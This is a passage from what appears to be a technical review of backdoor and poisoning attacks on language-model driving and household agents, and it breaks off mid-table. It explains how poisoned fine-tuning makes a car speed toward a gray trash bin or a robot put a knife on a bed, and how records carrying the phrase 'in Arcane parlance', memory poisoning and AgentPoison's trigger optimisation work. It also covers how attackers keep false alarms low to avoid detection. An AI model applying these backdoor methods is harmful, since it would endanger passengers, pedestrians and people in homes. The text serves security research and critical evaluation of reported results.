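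This makes no sense as driving advice, since a car can't pass an object in its own lane by speeding up. But the argument only has to connect the verdict to the action in text that the model is likely to generate. In a matching training example with a blue bin, the model learns to write that the law doesn't apply and to slow down.

### A knife on the bed

In VirtualHome, the trigger is any plan that includes the kitchen. If the user asks the robot to put a dish in the sink, the backdoored model first writes an ordinary program in which the robot walks to the kitchen, picks up a plate and puts it in the sink. The model then reviews the program in a comment, writing that the plan includes the kitchen and therefore calls for a second plan, to find a knife and put it on the bed. It then writes the code for those steps.

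The dish-washing steps stay in the program, so a robot that ran it from top to bottom would deal with the plate and then fetch the knife. Jiao and colleagues nevertheless describe the second plan as replacing the original one, but the attack counts as a success either way.

The kitchen trigger differs somewhat from the trash bin because it is a step in the model's own plan. This makes the attack similar to the one on the four-legged robot that reacted to its own recent movements. The kitchen's presence in the input can't set off the backdoor, since every VirtualHome prompt lists the kitchen among the available places and objects. The worked example in the prompt is also a kitchen task, putting away a wine glass, and it ends with a comment that nothing unusual applies. The backdoored model still fetches the knife, so its training outweighs a contrary example in the prompt.

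This attack works without anyone placing anything in the house, but the attacker can't choose when it happens. A backdoor that fires on most household chores would also be easy to notice.

### Success rates

BALD-scene is less reliable than the word trigger, which scored 100% in every one of the driving tests below.

| Model | ASR, HighwayEnv | ASR, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 78.0% |
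| LLaMA2-7B | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| PaLM2 | 100.0% | 36.0% |

The average of the six scores is 78.2%. GPT-3.5's ASR in VirtualHome was 0.85.

The abstract of Jiao and colleagues' paper reports success rates "exceeding 65%" and reaching up to 90%, but two of the six scores are above 90% and one is far below 65%. The range may come from the averages for each testbed, 89.8% on HighwayEnv and 66.7% on nuScenes. If so, the averages don't show that the attack failed about two times out of three on PaLM2 with nuScenes.

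The HighwayEnv column is hard to interpret because Jiao and colleagues never say what the trigger scene was. The trash bin was used in the nuScenes tests, and HighwayEnv's fixed template has no obvious place for one. The trigger might have been an unusual vehicle or a particular arrangement of traffic. Some triggers would be much easier for a model to recognize than others, so a score of 100% means little unless we know which one was used.

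The test used only 50 nuScenes scenes, so GPT-3.5's 78% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 87%, and LLaMA2's 86% with one from about 74% to 93%. The two models may therefore be equally vulnerable. The small sample can't explain PaLM2's much lower 36%. Jiao and colleagues don't discuss why the backdoor worked so much less often on PaLM2, and they tried only one model of each kind, so the cause could be the model, the training service or the settings.

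Jiao and colleagues made the 50 test scenes by adding a trash bin to the descriptions of scenes they had used for clean training. Because everything else stayed the same, the test isolates the effect of the bin, but it doesn't show how the backdoor behaves on unfamiliar streets, where it could work better or worse. The models had already learned a correct decision for each test street, which might have weakened the attack.

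### Is the trigger a scene or a phrase?

Jiao and colleagues present the scenario trigger as a high-level situation rather than a set of words, but their tests can't confirm this. To create the triggered inputs, they gave a language model four sample sentences to imitate, and all four contained the words "gray trash bin". A model that only detected those three words would do very well on these tests.

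The boundary scenarios don't rule this out, because they change the color or the object, which usually breaks up the phrase. A better test would keep the scene and change the wording, for example with a silver garbage can that blocks the lane. Another would keep the phrase and move the bin to the sidewalk. One of the four sample sentences put the bin on the right side of the road, where speeding past it might be harmless, so some of the inputs in the ASR test may have described a scene that wasn't the intended trigger.

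*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a later study of backdoors in vision-based household robots, classes BALD's gray bin as a static text trigger. That seems fair for the driving tests. The attack still keeps its main advantage, because the victim's system writes the phrase by itself. But the attacker depends on that system's vocabulary. If the description program uses "garbage can" or leaves out colors, the trigger may never appear.

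### From the camera to the text

In the nuScenes tests, no camera ever had to see the trash bin. The researchers wrote it into the descriptions. On a real road the attack has to get through an earlier step:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{the description names the object}) \times P(\text{backdoor fires} \mid \text{named}).$$

BALD measures only how often the attack works when the description names the bin. If the description named the bin half the time, the success rate on GPT-3.5 would fall from 78% to 39% for a single decision. A car makes many decisions as it approaches an object, so the attacker would get several chances, but the description has to mention the bin early enough for the acceleration to matter.

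A program that describes scenes is most likely to leave out small objects in odd places. *Vision and Language* (2026), a study of language in driving safety, discusses a collection of dashcam videos in which many hazards are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, or hard to make out, when a human driver starts to react.

Some vision-language models also answer from learned patterns and make little use of the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no questions about road images. The best three answered 76% to 78% of the questions about bad weather correctly, but the models still made confident driving decisions when the researchers replaced the image with a blank one. An earlier benchmark in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also included inputs without images, and Gangisetty and colleagues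 report that models still gave plausible answers.

The models also make different kinds of errors. SmolVLM answered correctly only 43.8% of the time when the right answer was yes, and Moondream only 46.5% of the time when it was no. A description program with SmolVLM's bias might leave out the trash bin, while one with Moondream's might report a bin that isn't there and set off the backdoor on an empty road. All six models have only two to eight billion parameters. Larger ones would probably do better, but carmakers are pushed toward small models because they need quick answers.

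Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) report a result more favorable to the attacker in *ReactBench-AD*. They added computer-generated pedestrians and cars to recordings of real drives, directly in the vehicle's path, and a standard object detector found the added object in 99.3% of the front-camera images. A decision module that got its text from a good detector would therefore rarely miss an object that large and close, although a trash bin is a less common category than a person or a car.

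A model is less certain to pick up the details of a scene. In one set of tests, the written reasoning of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 described the added car as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases, respectively. BALD's trigger depends on such a detail, because the bin has to be gray.

Theodoridis and colleagues also found that the Alpamayo models recognized the added pedestrians in their reasoning but mostly failed to avoid them. In the best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's planned paths were still unsafe. These models have no backdoor, so tests of a backdoor attack on a similar model should also measure how often the clean version hits the object. Jiao and colleagues don't report how often a clean model accelerates toward the trash bin. The rate is probably low when the scene description says that something is blocking the lane, but without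 it the ASR can't show how much of the behavior comes from the backdoor.

### Backdoors trained on images

An attacker can avoid the description step by training a model on pictures. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presented such an attack, BadVLMDriver, shortly before BALD appeared. It makes a vision-language model recommend sudden acceleration or braking when a chosen object, such as a football or a balloon, is in view.

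The training data resemble BALD's. An image-editing model added the object to photographs from nuScenes, and a language model changed the safe answer into a dangerous one. The training data also included each original photograph with its original answer, so the model being trained could learn that the object determined which answer to give.

Ni and colleagues then tested the backdoor on real photographs, some their own and some from the internet. The results below are for the LLaVA-1.5 model and sudden acceleration.

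| Trigger object | ASR, edited nuScenes images | ASR, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Balloon | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| Football | 65.2% | 92.0% |

The balloon result is the strongest, with 100 photographs of people holding a red balloon. It is also the most worrying, because the car would hit the person holding the trigger. The success rate for sudden braking in the same photographs was lower, at 70%. Ni and colleagues report using 25 photographs each for the cone and the football. Each photograph would then count for four percentage points, which doesn't fit the cone's 65%, so the cone result needs some caution.

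Unlike BALD, this experiment required the model to find a real object in a real picture, and the attack still usually worked. It failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one full of bicycles. Like BALD's nuScenes tests, the experiment did not have the model control a moving car.

Zhan and colleagues adapted BALD's invented law for a simulated household agent that sees through a camera. The backdoored agent writes that it has seen a knife, which satisfies the "KNIFE law". It then abandons its task, picks up the knife and puts it on the sofa. In a second simulator, the trigger is a vase and the harmful action is to drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average, so the agent must keep following the attacker's plan long after the trigger first appears.

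Ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of clean and poisoned examples didn't work very well, so Zhan and colleagues added a second training stage. It used pairs of pictures of the same moment, one with the trigger object and one without. The model learned to prefer the harmful action when the object was present and the normal action when it was absent.

| Model | Knife, ordinary fine-tuning | Knife, with paired images | Vase, ordinary fine-tuning | Vase, with paired images |
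|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 46.5% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | not tested | 55.8% | not tested |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support the second stage for images, so GPT-4o has only the first score. With ordinary fine-tuning, the six results range from 32.4% to 69.0%, all below BALD's average of 78.2% on text and its 0.85 in VirtualHome. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and these agents can fail at a multi-step plan even after the backdoor activates. But the lower scores would be consistent with a trigger being harder to learn from pictures, where a vase looks different from every angle, than from a sentence that always names it. In many of the failures with the vase, the agent never reacted to it because it was small or partly hidden.

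Because inserting words is difficult, other researchers have also turned to triggers in the scene. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes triggers such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a plaid shirt. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. After training, the model erases a particular kind of rider from its predictions, so a planner that relies on those predictions may steer toward the rider. Unlike BALD-scene, which needs the system to report the trigger object correctly, this attack makes the object disappear.

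*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes GLA, an attack that combines graffiti on a wall with a question in a different language from the training questions, for example Chinese instead of English. The abstract reports a 90% ASR with 10% of the data poisoned, but in the detailed results the ASR at that level is 100% on both models attacked. The 90% figure is the larger model's average over three poisoning levels, from 2.5% to 10%.

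The graffiti contributes little to this. Wang and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two triggers, and the average success rates were as follows.

| Trigger | ASR, smaller model | ASR, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Other language only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Both | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On the larger model, the change of language worked slightly better alone than with the graffiti. Each individual score is a multiple of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 test cases per setting, so the small differences are not meaningful. The gap between the effects of graffiti and language is far too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image encoder, which they left unchanged during training, responds only weakly to texture on walls. They also added the graffiti digitally, so it was not tested through a camera on a real street.

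GLA is therefore weak evidence for scenario triggers, although it appears to use one. Its effective trigger is in the question, as with BALD-word, but an ordinary user could supply it by speaking Chinese to the car.

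## How can accurate knowledge in a database set off a backdoor?

In BALD-RAG, the knowledge-trigger attack, the attacker adds a record to the database that the decision module consults. The record describes a particular scene and gives the correct decision for it, but it also contains a rare phrase, "in Arcane parlance". When the car meets a similar scene, the retriever copies the record into the prompt, and the phrase activates the backdoor that the attacker trained into the model.

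The attacker doesn't alter the query, and someone who checked the record for errors would find sound advice containing an odd phrase. The attack needs both the altered model and the altered database, because the marked record only gives a clean model a good example to follow, and a clean database doesn't contain the phrase that triggers the backdoor.

### A good example that leads to a bad decision

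In a HighwayEnv example from Jiao and colleagues, a database record describes a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, directly ahead in the left lane. The times to collision are 4.8 seconds on the left and 7.7 seconds on the right, and the record recommends the right lane. The current situation is the one from the word-trigger example, where the right lane is also safer, but the query doesn't contain the trigger phrase. The backdoored model still picks the left lane because the phrase is in the record.

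The model therefore does the opposite of the decision in the retrieved example. In BadChain, the prompt attack described earlier, the worked examples contain the wrong answer, and the model only has to imitate them. Imitating BALD-RAG's record would produce a safe decision, so the fine-tuning has to be strong enough to override the record's influence.

Training works much as it does for the word trigger, except that the phrase appears in a worked example instead of the query. The record and the current scene don't have to match during training. In one nuScenes example, the record describes a narrow road at night and recommends slowing down, while the current scene is a leafy suburban street in good light. The poisoned reasoning is a single sentence claiming that the phrase means the vehicle should accelerate in any situation. A model trained this way should react to the phrase in any record,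 so the attacker can choose the scene later.

### Getting the record into the prompt

Records compete for a place in the prompt. The system retrieves only the one whose Sentence-BERT vector $v_i$ is closest to the current scene's vector $u$. If $M$ is the set of marked records and $C$ the set of clean ones, the attack can begin only when

$$\max_{i \in M} \cos(u, v_i) \;>\; \max_{j \in C} \cos(u, v_j).$$

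A marked record can be very similar to the current scene and still lose to a clean record that is slightly more similar.

Let $R$ be the event that a marked record wins and $A$ the event that the model takes the attacker's action. Then

$$P(A) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(A \mid \text{not } R).$$

Without the marked record, the model should behave normally, so the last term is close to zero. The end-to-end attack success rate (ASR) is then roughly the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate after retrieval. On nuScenes, that is 35.5% × 100% = 35.5%.

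| Model | HighwayEnv, ASR | nuScenes, ASR over all scenes | nuScenes, ASR after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100.0% | 35.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.8% | 35.5% | 100% |
| PaLM2 | 95.2% | 35.5% | 100% |

All three models scored 35.5% on nuScenes, or 11 of 31 scenes, because they share a retriever. Jiao and colleagues tested scenes with a gray trash bin in the road, using a database of three marked records and 25 clean ones. Sentence-BERT chose the record before the language model received any input, so the same 11 scenes retrieved a marked record each time, and every model then accelerated. The rate therefore depends on Sentence-BERT and this small database, and would probably have been the same for any language model that reliably followed the phrase.

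With 31 scenes, the true retrieval rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 53%. The attack succeeded in all 11 scenes where retrieval worked, but the true success rate in such scenes could be as low as about 74%. A rate that low is less likely given that three models had perfect scores. The paper's abstract reports nearly 100% success for knowledge injection, but on nuScenes this holds only for scenes where retrieval had already worked.

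The HighwayEnv column shows that GPT-3.5 took the attacker's lane every time, so the marked record must have been in the prompt every time. If the other two models were tested on the same scenes with the same retriever, the attack's few failures on them happened after retrieval, when the models saw the phrase but did not respond as trained.

In VirtualHome, where the researchers again attacked only GPT-3.5, the ASR was 1.00. The backdoored model's success rate on ordinary chores was 0.40, the same as for a model fine-tuned without the backdoor and run without retrieval. In most cases, the backdoor also did little harm to accuracy on clean driving scenes. The largest drop was on nuScenes, where PaLM2 with retrieval scored 72% with the backdoor and 84% without it. This difference of six scenes out of 50 could be due to chance.

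### Why a rare scene works better

Jiao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two driving tests to how detailed the scene is. A gray trash bin is fairly generic, whereas a red Mazda CX-5 with hazard lights is specific and rare.

A simplified model shows why this could matter. Suppose each description's vector is a mixture of its background (road, weather, buildings) and one distinctive object, with weight $w$ on the object. The query and the marked record share the object, while the clean record doesn't contain it. Let $\rho_m$ be the similarity between the query's background and the marked record's, and $\rho_c$ the same for the clean record. If all these components have length one and the object is unrelated to the backgrounds, the scores are

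$$\cos_{\text{marked}} = \frac{(1-w)^2\rho_m + w^2}{(1-w)^2 + w^2}, \qquad \cos_{\text{clean}} = \frac{(1-w)\,\rho_c}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}}.$$

If $\rho_m = 0.60$ and $\rho_c = 0.62$, the clean record has a slightly better background match. When the object has a weight of 0.1, the clean record scores higher, at 0.616 to the marked record's 0.605. When the object has a weight of 0.5, the marked record scores much higher, at 0.80 to the clean record's 0.44.

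Real sentence vectors don't divide this cleanly, but the pattern fits the two tests. A nuScenes description has several sentences about buildings, trees, traffic and weather, and only one mentions the bin. A HighwayEnv description is short, so two sentences about unusual cars make up much of it.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the two tests used different databases. On HighwayEnv, the other records included merging and turning, which may have been easy to tell apart from a lane change. A better experiment would put a generic scene and a specific one into the same database and compare their retrieval rates.

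A detailed trigger is also harder to use on a real road. As with the scenario trigger, the car's software has to describe the object in words, including the Mazda's color, its hazard lights and perhaps its model. HighwayEnv draws other cars as plain colored rectangles, so the Mazda can only have existed in the text. For reliable retrieval, an attacker therefore needs a scene that is unusual enough to stand out but that the software will still describe in the expected words.

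Repeated decisions during an approach may help the attacker less than they do with the scenario trigger. The background hardly changes in those few seconds, so a clean record that matches better than the poisoned one at the first decision will often match better at the later ones too.

### Choosing the scene after training

BALD-RAG's main advantage over the scenario trigger is that an attacker can change the scene while the model is in use, by writing a new record. BALD-scene trains one scene into the model, so an attacker who wants a different one has to train and distribute a new model. Jiao and colleagues claim this advantage but don't report a test in which they changed the scene after training. The mismatched nuScenes example suggests that it would work, since the model evidently doesn't need to learn a particular scene, but their HighwayEnv training example already contains the red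 Mazda.

The attack works only if the victim downloads the backdoored model and also connects it to a database that the attacker can write to. Even then, the attacker can't be sure that the marked record will be retrieved in the intended scene and nowhere else.

BALD's attacker can query the retriever, and so can reword a record until it ranks first. This makes the attacker more capable than the black-box attacker in PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on retrieval databases, who can't query the retriever at all. Jiao and colleagues nevertheless call their setting the black-box setting of PoisonedRAG.

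### Inserting false statements instead

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) needs no backdoored model, because the records added to the database contain the false claims. The researchers chose factual questions and a wrong answer for each, such as naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. They then put short passages supporting each wrong answer into the database. An ordinary language model retrieved the passages and repeated the claims.

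For the attack to work, the retriever must select each passage for the target question, and the model must give the wrong answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues built each passage from two parts, one for each of these conditions. When the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is the question itself, since no other text resembles it more closely.

Both the question and the false statement contribute to the attack's success. In a test on questions answered from 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, passages containing only the question filled every retrieved slot but produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Passages containing only the false statement filled 48% of the slots and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time. Combining the two, with five inserted passages per question, filled 96% of the slots and produced the wrong answer 97% of the time.

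These results show that PoisonedRAG attacks retrieval and response together well on factual questions, so Jiao and colleagues' criticism that it struggles to do both is hard to accept. BALD-RAG has a stronger claim to improve on PoisonedRAG in two other ways. PoisonedRAG's passages are false, so a fact-checker could catch them. Its attacker also needs to know the question in advance, but a driving system's query is a new description of the road, which the attacker can't copy word for word. BALD-RAG uses a detailed scene instead.

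PoisonedRAG also works only when the system retrieves more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Zou and colleagues inserted five poisoned texts per question, and their system retrieved five texts, so all the retrieved texts could be poisoned. BALD's system retrieves one record, so if a marked record ranks first, the prompt contains no other retrieved record.

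### A trigger that steers the retriever

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, also attack without fine-tuning the victim's model, but they put a trigger phrase in both the query and the poisoned records. A search algorithm chooses the phrase for its effect on the retriever. If $E$ is the program that turns text into vectors, $q \oplus x$ is a query $q$ with the trigger $x$ added, and $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centers of the clusters that normal records form, the algorithm looks for a trigger that minimizes

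$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus x) - c_n\rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x)\rVert.$$

Here $Q$ is a sample of ordinary queries, $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average vector of the triggered queries, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The first term pushes triggered queries away from normal records. The second pulls them close together, so that any query with the trigger lands next to the poisoned records. The trigger phrase must also read naturally and produce the harmful action once the records are in the prompt.

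One system they attacked was Agent-Driver, a driving agent with a memory of 23,000 past experiences. They added 20 poisoned records, fewer than one in a thousand. The harmful action they tried to trigger was a sudden stop. They tested two language models, each with two retrievers trained in different ways.

| Model and retriever | Only poisoned records retrieved | Sudden stop after such retrieval | Unsafe path | Clean accuracy, with attack / without |
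|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.1% / 91.6% |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 59.6% | 92.0% / 92.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 54.7% | 84.0% / 83.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 58.9% | 82.4% / 83.0% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of triggered cases that end in a sudden stop, which is about 55% for GPT-3.5 and 74% to 77% for LLaMA3. The abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval step rather than the full attack.

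The column for unsafe paths is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues count a success when the planned path over the next three seconds differs from the recorded one by more than a set amount, even if it wouldn't cause a collision. Some paths probably cross that threshold without an attack. A weaker method, tested on LLaMA3 with the contrastive retriever, filled the prompt with poisoned records only 12.5% of the time, yet 42.5% of its paths counted as unsafe. Partly poisoned prompts may explain some of these cases. The comparison doesn't include the rate for an agent under no attack, so it is unclear how much of AgentPoison's 55% to 60% comes from the attack.

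AgentPoison also uses accurate records. To attack a driving agent, Chen and colleagues took real examples in which stopping was the correct decision and added only the trigger phrase, which the model then associated with stopping. These records pair the trigger with the action the attacker wants, so an investigator could notice that every record with the odd phrase ends in a stop. BALD-RAG's records instead contain the safe action, and they lead to a dangerous one only when the altered model uses them.

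AgentPoison has a retrieval rate of about 80% against 23,000 competing records, far better than BALD-RAG's 35.5% against 25. It achieves this by putting the trigger in the query, so someone has to insert the phrase while the system is running, as with the word trigger. Chen and colleagues also assume full access to the program that produces the vectors, although they found that triggers often worked on others. BALD-RAG avoids both requirements but depends on a scene that the retriever may not distinguish from others.

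### Poisoned memory in agents that run for many steps

Newer studies have tested poisoned records in agents that reuse their memory as they work. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive. It sorted the attacks by whether the trigger enters through the agent's planning, memory or tools. The memory attacks include PoisonedRAG, AgentPoison and TrojanRAG, which plants a backdoor in the retriever.

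For GPT models, the abstract reports that triggers persisted in 77.97% of memory attacks, compared with 43.58% of planning attacks and 60.28% of tool attacks. In the detailed results, these figures are average attack success rates, which measure how often the harmful behavior occurred, not how long a trigger stayed active. The averages leave out the web agent, on which the three memory attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time with GPT-4o mini. Including those results would lower the memory average to about 68%.

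The driving results depend heavily on the model. AgentPoison succeeded 95.2% of the time on GPT-5 mini but 39.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the five open models, the three memory attacks succeeded 15% to 88% of the time, while the planning attack BadChain succeeded more than 92% of the time on every model, so memory is not always the most vulnerable part. Even without an attack, the closed models made correct driving decisions only 40% to 64% of the time. Feng and colleagues don't separate retrieval from what happens afterwards, which makes it hard to tell why the models differ.

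Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) do make that separation in *MemoryDojo*, using office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Their attacker has no access to the database but plants an instruction in one piece of text the agent reads, such as an email. The agent's own memory system may then store the instruction. The researchers ran the agent through a series of later tasks and measured how often it retrieved the instruction and how often it carried it out. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

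| Memory system | Later tasks with poison retrieved | Harmful action after retrieval | Harmful action over all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, as in the BALD-RAG calculation, but here the second of those rates is the lower one for every system. An ordinary model acted on the stored instruction at most one time in four. Optimizing the instruction for each memory system raised the rate of harmful action after retrieval to 47% for A-MEM and 64% for Letta. BALD's fine-tuned models acted on the phrase nearly every time. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that an attack is more effective when it alters the model as well as the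 database.

The study also shows how a record could get into a database that the attacker can't write to. Four of the five memory systems stored some form of the planted text in at least about 98% of runs. Mem0 did so in only 61%, possibly because it extracts facts from a session instead of saving it whole. Such a system might well drop the phrase "in Arcane parlance", which contains no facts, and the marked record would then be harmless.

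Poisoned records can also lead to new ones. Yang and colleagues found that, depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one later memory that had copied the instruction from the memory that first stored it. BALD's backdoored models repeat the trigger phrase in their reasoning, so a car that saved its own decisions for later use could create new marked records without the attacker's help. These records would no longer be accurate, because they would contain the harmful decision as well as the phrase. Jiao and colleagues don't report a test with a database that grows in this way.

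An attack is less likely to work when the agent already has many harmless memories. Yang and colleagues gave agents about 50 earlier conversations before the attack. The share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved the poison fell by more than 30 percentage points for A-MEM and Memora. For Letta it fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never carried out the attacker's instruction. BALD's nuScenes database had 25 clean records, whereas a company's driving database could have many thousands. A system would probably retrieve a generic scene such as the trash bin less often from a database that large, unless the attacker could add many more marked records or find a scene that few clean ones resemble.

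## How often does each trigger fire by accident?

A backdoor that fires by accident can hurt people the attacker didn't target, such as the passengers of a car that speeds up toward a blue trash bin. It can also expose the attack, because an unexplained acceleration gives the car's owner a reason to inspect the model. Jiao and colleagues therefore rule out using so much poisoned data that the backdoor fires unexpectedly.

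A backdoor whose trigger is a gray bin in the lane can fire by accident on an unrelated input, such as an empty road, or on a near miss, such as a blue bin. It can also fire on the exact trigger when nobody has set it up, for example when the wind blows a gray bin into the lane. Better training can reduce the first two kinds of accident, but it can't prevent the third, because the model receives the same description whether the wind or the attacker put the bin there. The attacker can make the third kind less likely only by choosing a rarer trigger.

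BALD's false alarm rate (FAR) is how often a trigger fires on near misses, and Jiao and colleagues measured it only for the scenario trigger. There are no such figures for the word and knowledge triggers, so any estimate must be based on how those triggers work and on other studies.

### False alarms on near misses

The table sets each FAR beside the attack success rate (ASR) of the same model.

| Model | ASR, HighwayEnv | FAR, HighwayEnv | ASR, nuScenes | FAR, nuScenes |
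|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 13.1% | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 74.2% | 22.6% | 86.0% | 16.0% |
| PaLM2 | 100.0% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |

PaLM2 shows the trade-off most clearly. On HighwayEnv, its backdoor fired in every trigger scene, but also in 42% of the boundary scenarios. On nuScenes, it almost never fired by mistake but missed nearly two thirds of the real triggers. A low FAR means little by itself, because a backdoor that never fired would have a FAR of 0%.

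A simple way to combine the two rates is to subtract one from the other:

$$J = \text{ASR} - \text{FAR}.$$

$J$ is zero if the backdoor fires equally often with and without the trigger. PaLM2 on nuScenes has the best FAR of the six but the worst $J$, at 34 percentage points. GPT-3.5 on HighwayEnv has the best $J$, at 82 points, but the HighwayEnv trigger scene is undisclosed, so it's unclear how closely the boundary scenarios resembled it.

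### What brought the rate down

Jiao and colleagues tested their training method on GPT-3.5 by adding its three parts one at a time. The scores in the last row of the results table match GPT-3.5's main nuScenes scores.

| Training design | Accuracy | ASR | FAR | ASR minus FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special design | 66% | 94% | 96% | −2 points |
| Rewriting by a language model | 60% | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
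| Rewriting and boundary data | 54% | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Rewriting, boundary data and contrastive reasoning | 64% | 78% | 12% | 66 points |

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker just adds trigger scenes with malicious reasoning and the decision to accelerate. The resulting model accelerated toward almost anything in the lane, whether or not it was a gray trash bin. It had apparently learned to accelerate when an object was in the way, but not everywhere, since it still made the right decision in 66% of ordinary scenes.

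Having a language model rewrite the malicious reasoning lowered the FAR from 96% to 72%, perhaps because the new reasoning emphasizes the gray bin, which leads the fine-tuned model to check for it.

Adding boundary data cut the FAR to 10%, but the ASR also fell, to 18%. The gap between the two rates stayed at 8 points, so the model got no better at telling a gray bin from a blue one. The training set now contained nearly identical descriptions with opposite decisions, and the model mostly chose the safe decision.

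Adding contrastive reasoning, in which the model checks whether the invented "law" applies, brought the ASR back up to 78% while the FAR rose only to 12%. The model gained nearly all of its ability to tell the scenes apart at this step. The step depends on the boundary data, though, because those are the examples in which the model writes that the law doesn't apply. Jiao and colleagues didn't test contrastive reasoning without the boundary data, so we can't tell from the ablation how much each contributes.

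They summarize the result as an 87.5% reduction in FAR, with accuracy falling by 3.0% and ASR by 17.0%. These are relative changes. In percentage points, FAR fell by 84, accuracy by 2 and ASR by 16. The changes in accuracy could all be noise, since even the drop from 66% to 54% is only six scenes out of 50.

An attacker can also adjust the trade-off by changing the mix of training examples. When Jiao and colleagues used more trigger scenes for each boundary scenario, the backdoor fired more reliably on the trigger but raised more false alarms. An attacker who needs one crash at a chosen place might accept the false alarms, but they would be a serious problem for one who wants the model to stay in use for months.

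### How precise is a FAR of 12%?

The nuScenes test used boundary versions of 50 scenes, so 12% means the backdoor fired in six of them. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 6% to 24%. LLaMA2's 16% is eight scenes, with an interval of about 8% to 29%, so the test doesn't show which of the two models has the higher false-alarm rate. PaLM2's 2% is a single scene, and its true rate could be as high as 10%.

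The size of the HighwayEnv test is less clear. LLaMA2's scores there, 74.2% and 22.6%, would fit 31 scenes or a multiple of 31. With only 31 scenes, its true FAR could be anywhere from about 11% to 40%.

A larger test of the same kind would still leave out many near misses. The test scenes differ from the trigger in the color of the bin or the type of object, and the model was trained on both differences through the boundary data. On a real street, a more common near miss is probably a gray trash bin at the curb on collection day, which matches the trigger's color and object but doesn't block the lane. The instructions for making boundary data didn't ask for such a scene, and a model that responds mainly to the words "gray trash bin" might fire on it almost as often as on the real trigger.

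### Common near misses and rare triggers

How many accidents a FAR of 12% would cause depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose that a car meets a boundary scenario once in 1,000 decisions and a true trigger scene once in 100,000, and that the attacker staged every trigger scene. These frequencies are invented for illustration. With GPT-3.5's nuScenes rates, the ratio of accidental to intended firings is

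$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.12}{0.00001 \times 0.78} \approx 15.$$

About 94% of all firings would then be accidents. Given the uncertainty in the FAR alone, there could be about 7 to 30 accidents for each intended firing. PaLM2 has a low FAR, but its backdoor also misses most real triggers, so there would still be between five and six accidents per intended firing.

At one decision per second, the trigger would fire by accident in this car about every 2.3 hours, and the attacker would probably lose the backdoor within days. If both kinds of scene were 100 times rarer, the ratio would stay at 15, but the accidental firings would be about 230 hours apart. A single owner might mistake one for an ordinary malfunction, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars on the road at the same time would have one about every 14 minutes. Because a car makes several decisions about the same object, the firings would tend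 to cluster, and there would be fewer separate incidents than these figures suggest.

Accidental firings on unrelated inputs could matter even more. In this example, about 99.9% of decisions involve neither a boundary scenario nor a trigger. If the backdoor fired on one in 1,000 of those, these accidents would outnumber the ones from near misses by about eight to one. A test on 50 ordinary scenes can't rule this out, because even if the backdoor never fired in the test, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

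### Accidents on unrelated inputs

Jiao and colleagues don't count how often the backdoor fires on unrelated inputs, but the accuracy scores on HighwayEnv give an upper limit. In those tests, the backdoor picks the lane with less time before a collision, so every accidental firing counts as a wrong answer, and the rate of accidental firings can't be higher than the model's error rate.

| Model | Errors, honest fine-tuning | Errors, word trigger | Errors, scenario trigger |
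|---|---|---|---|
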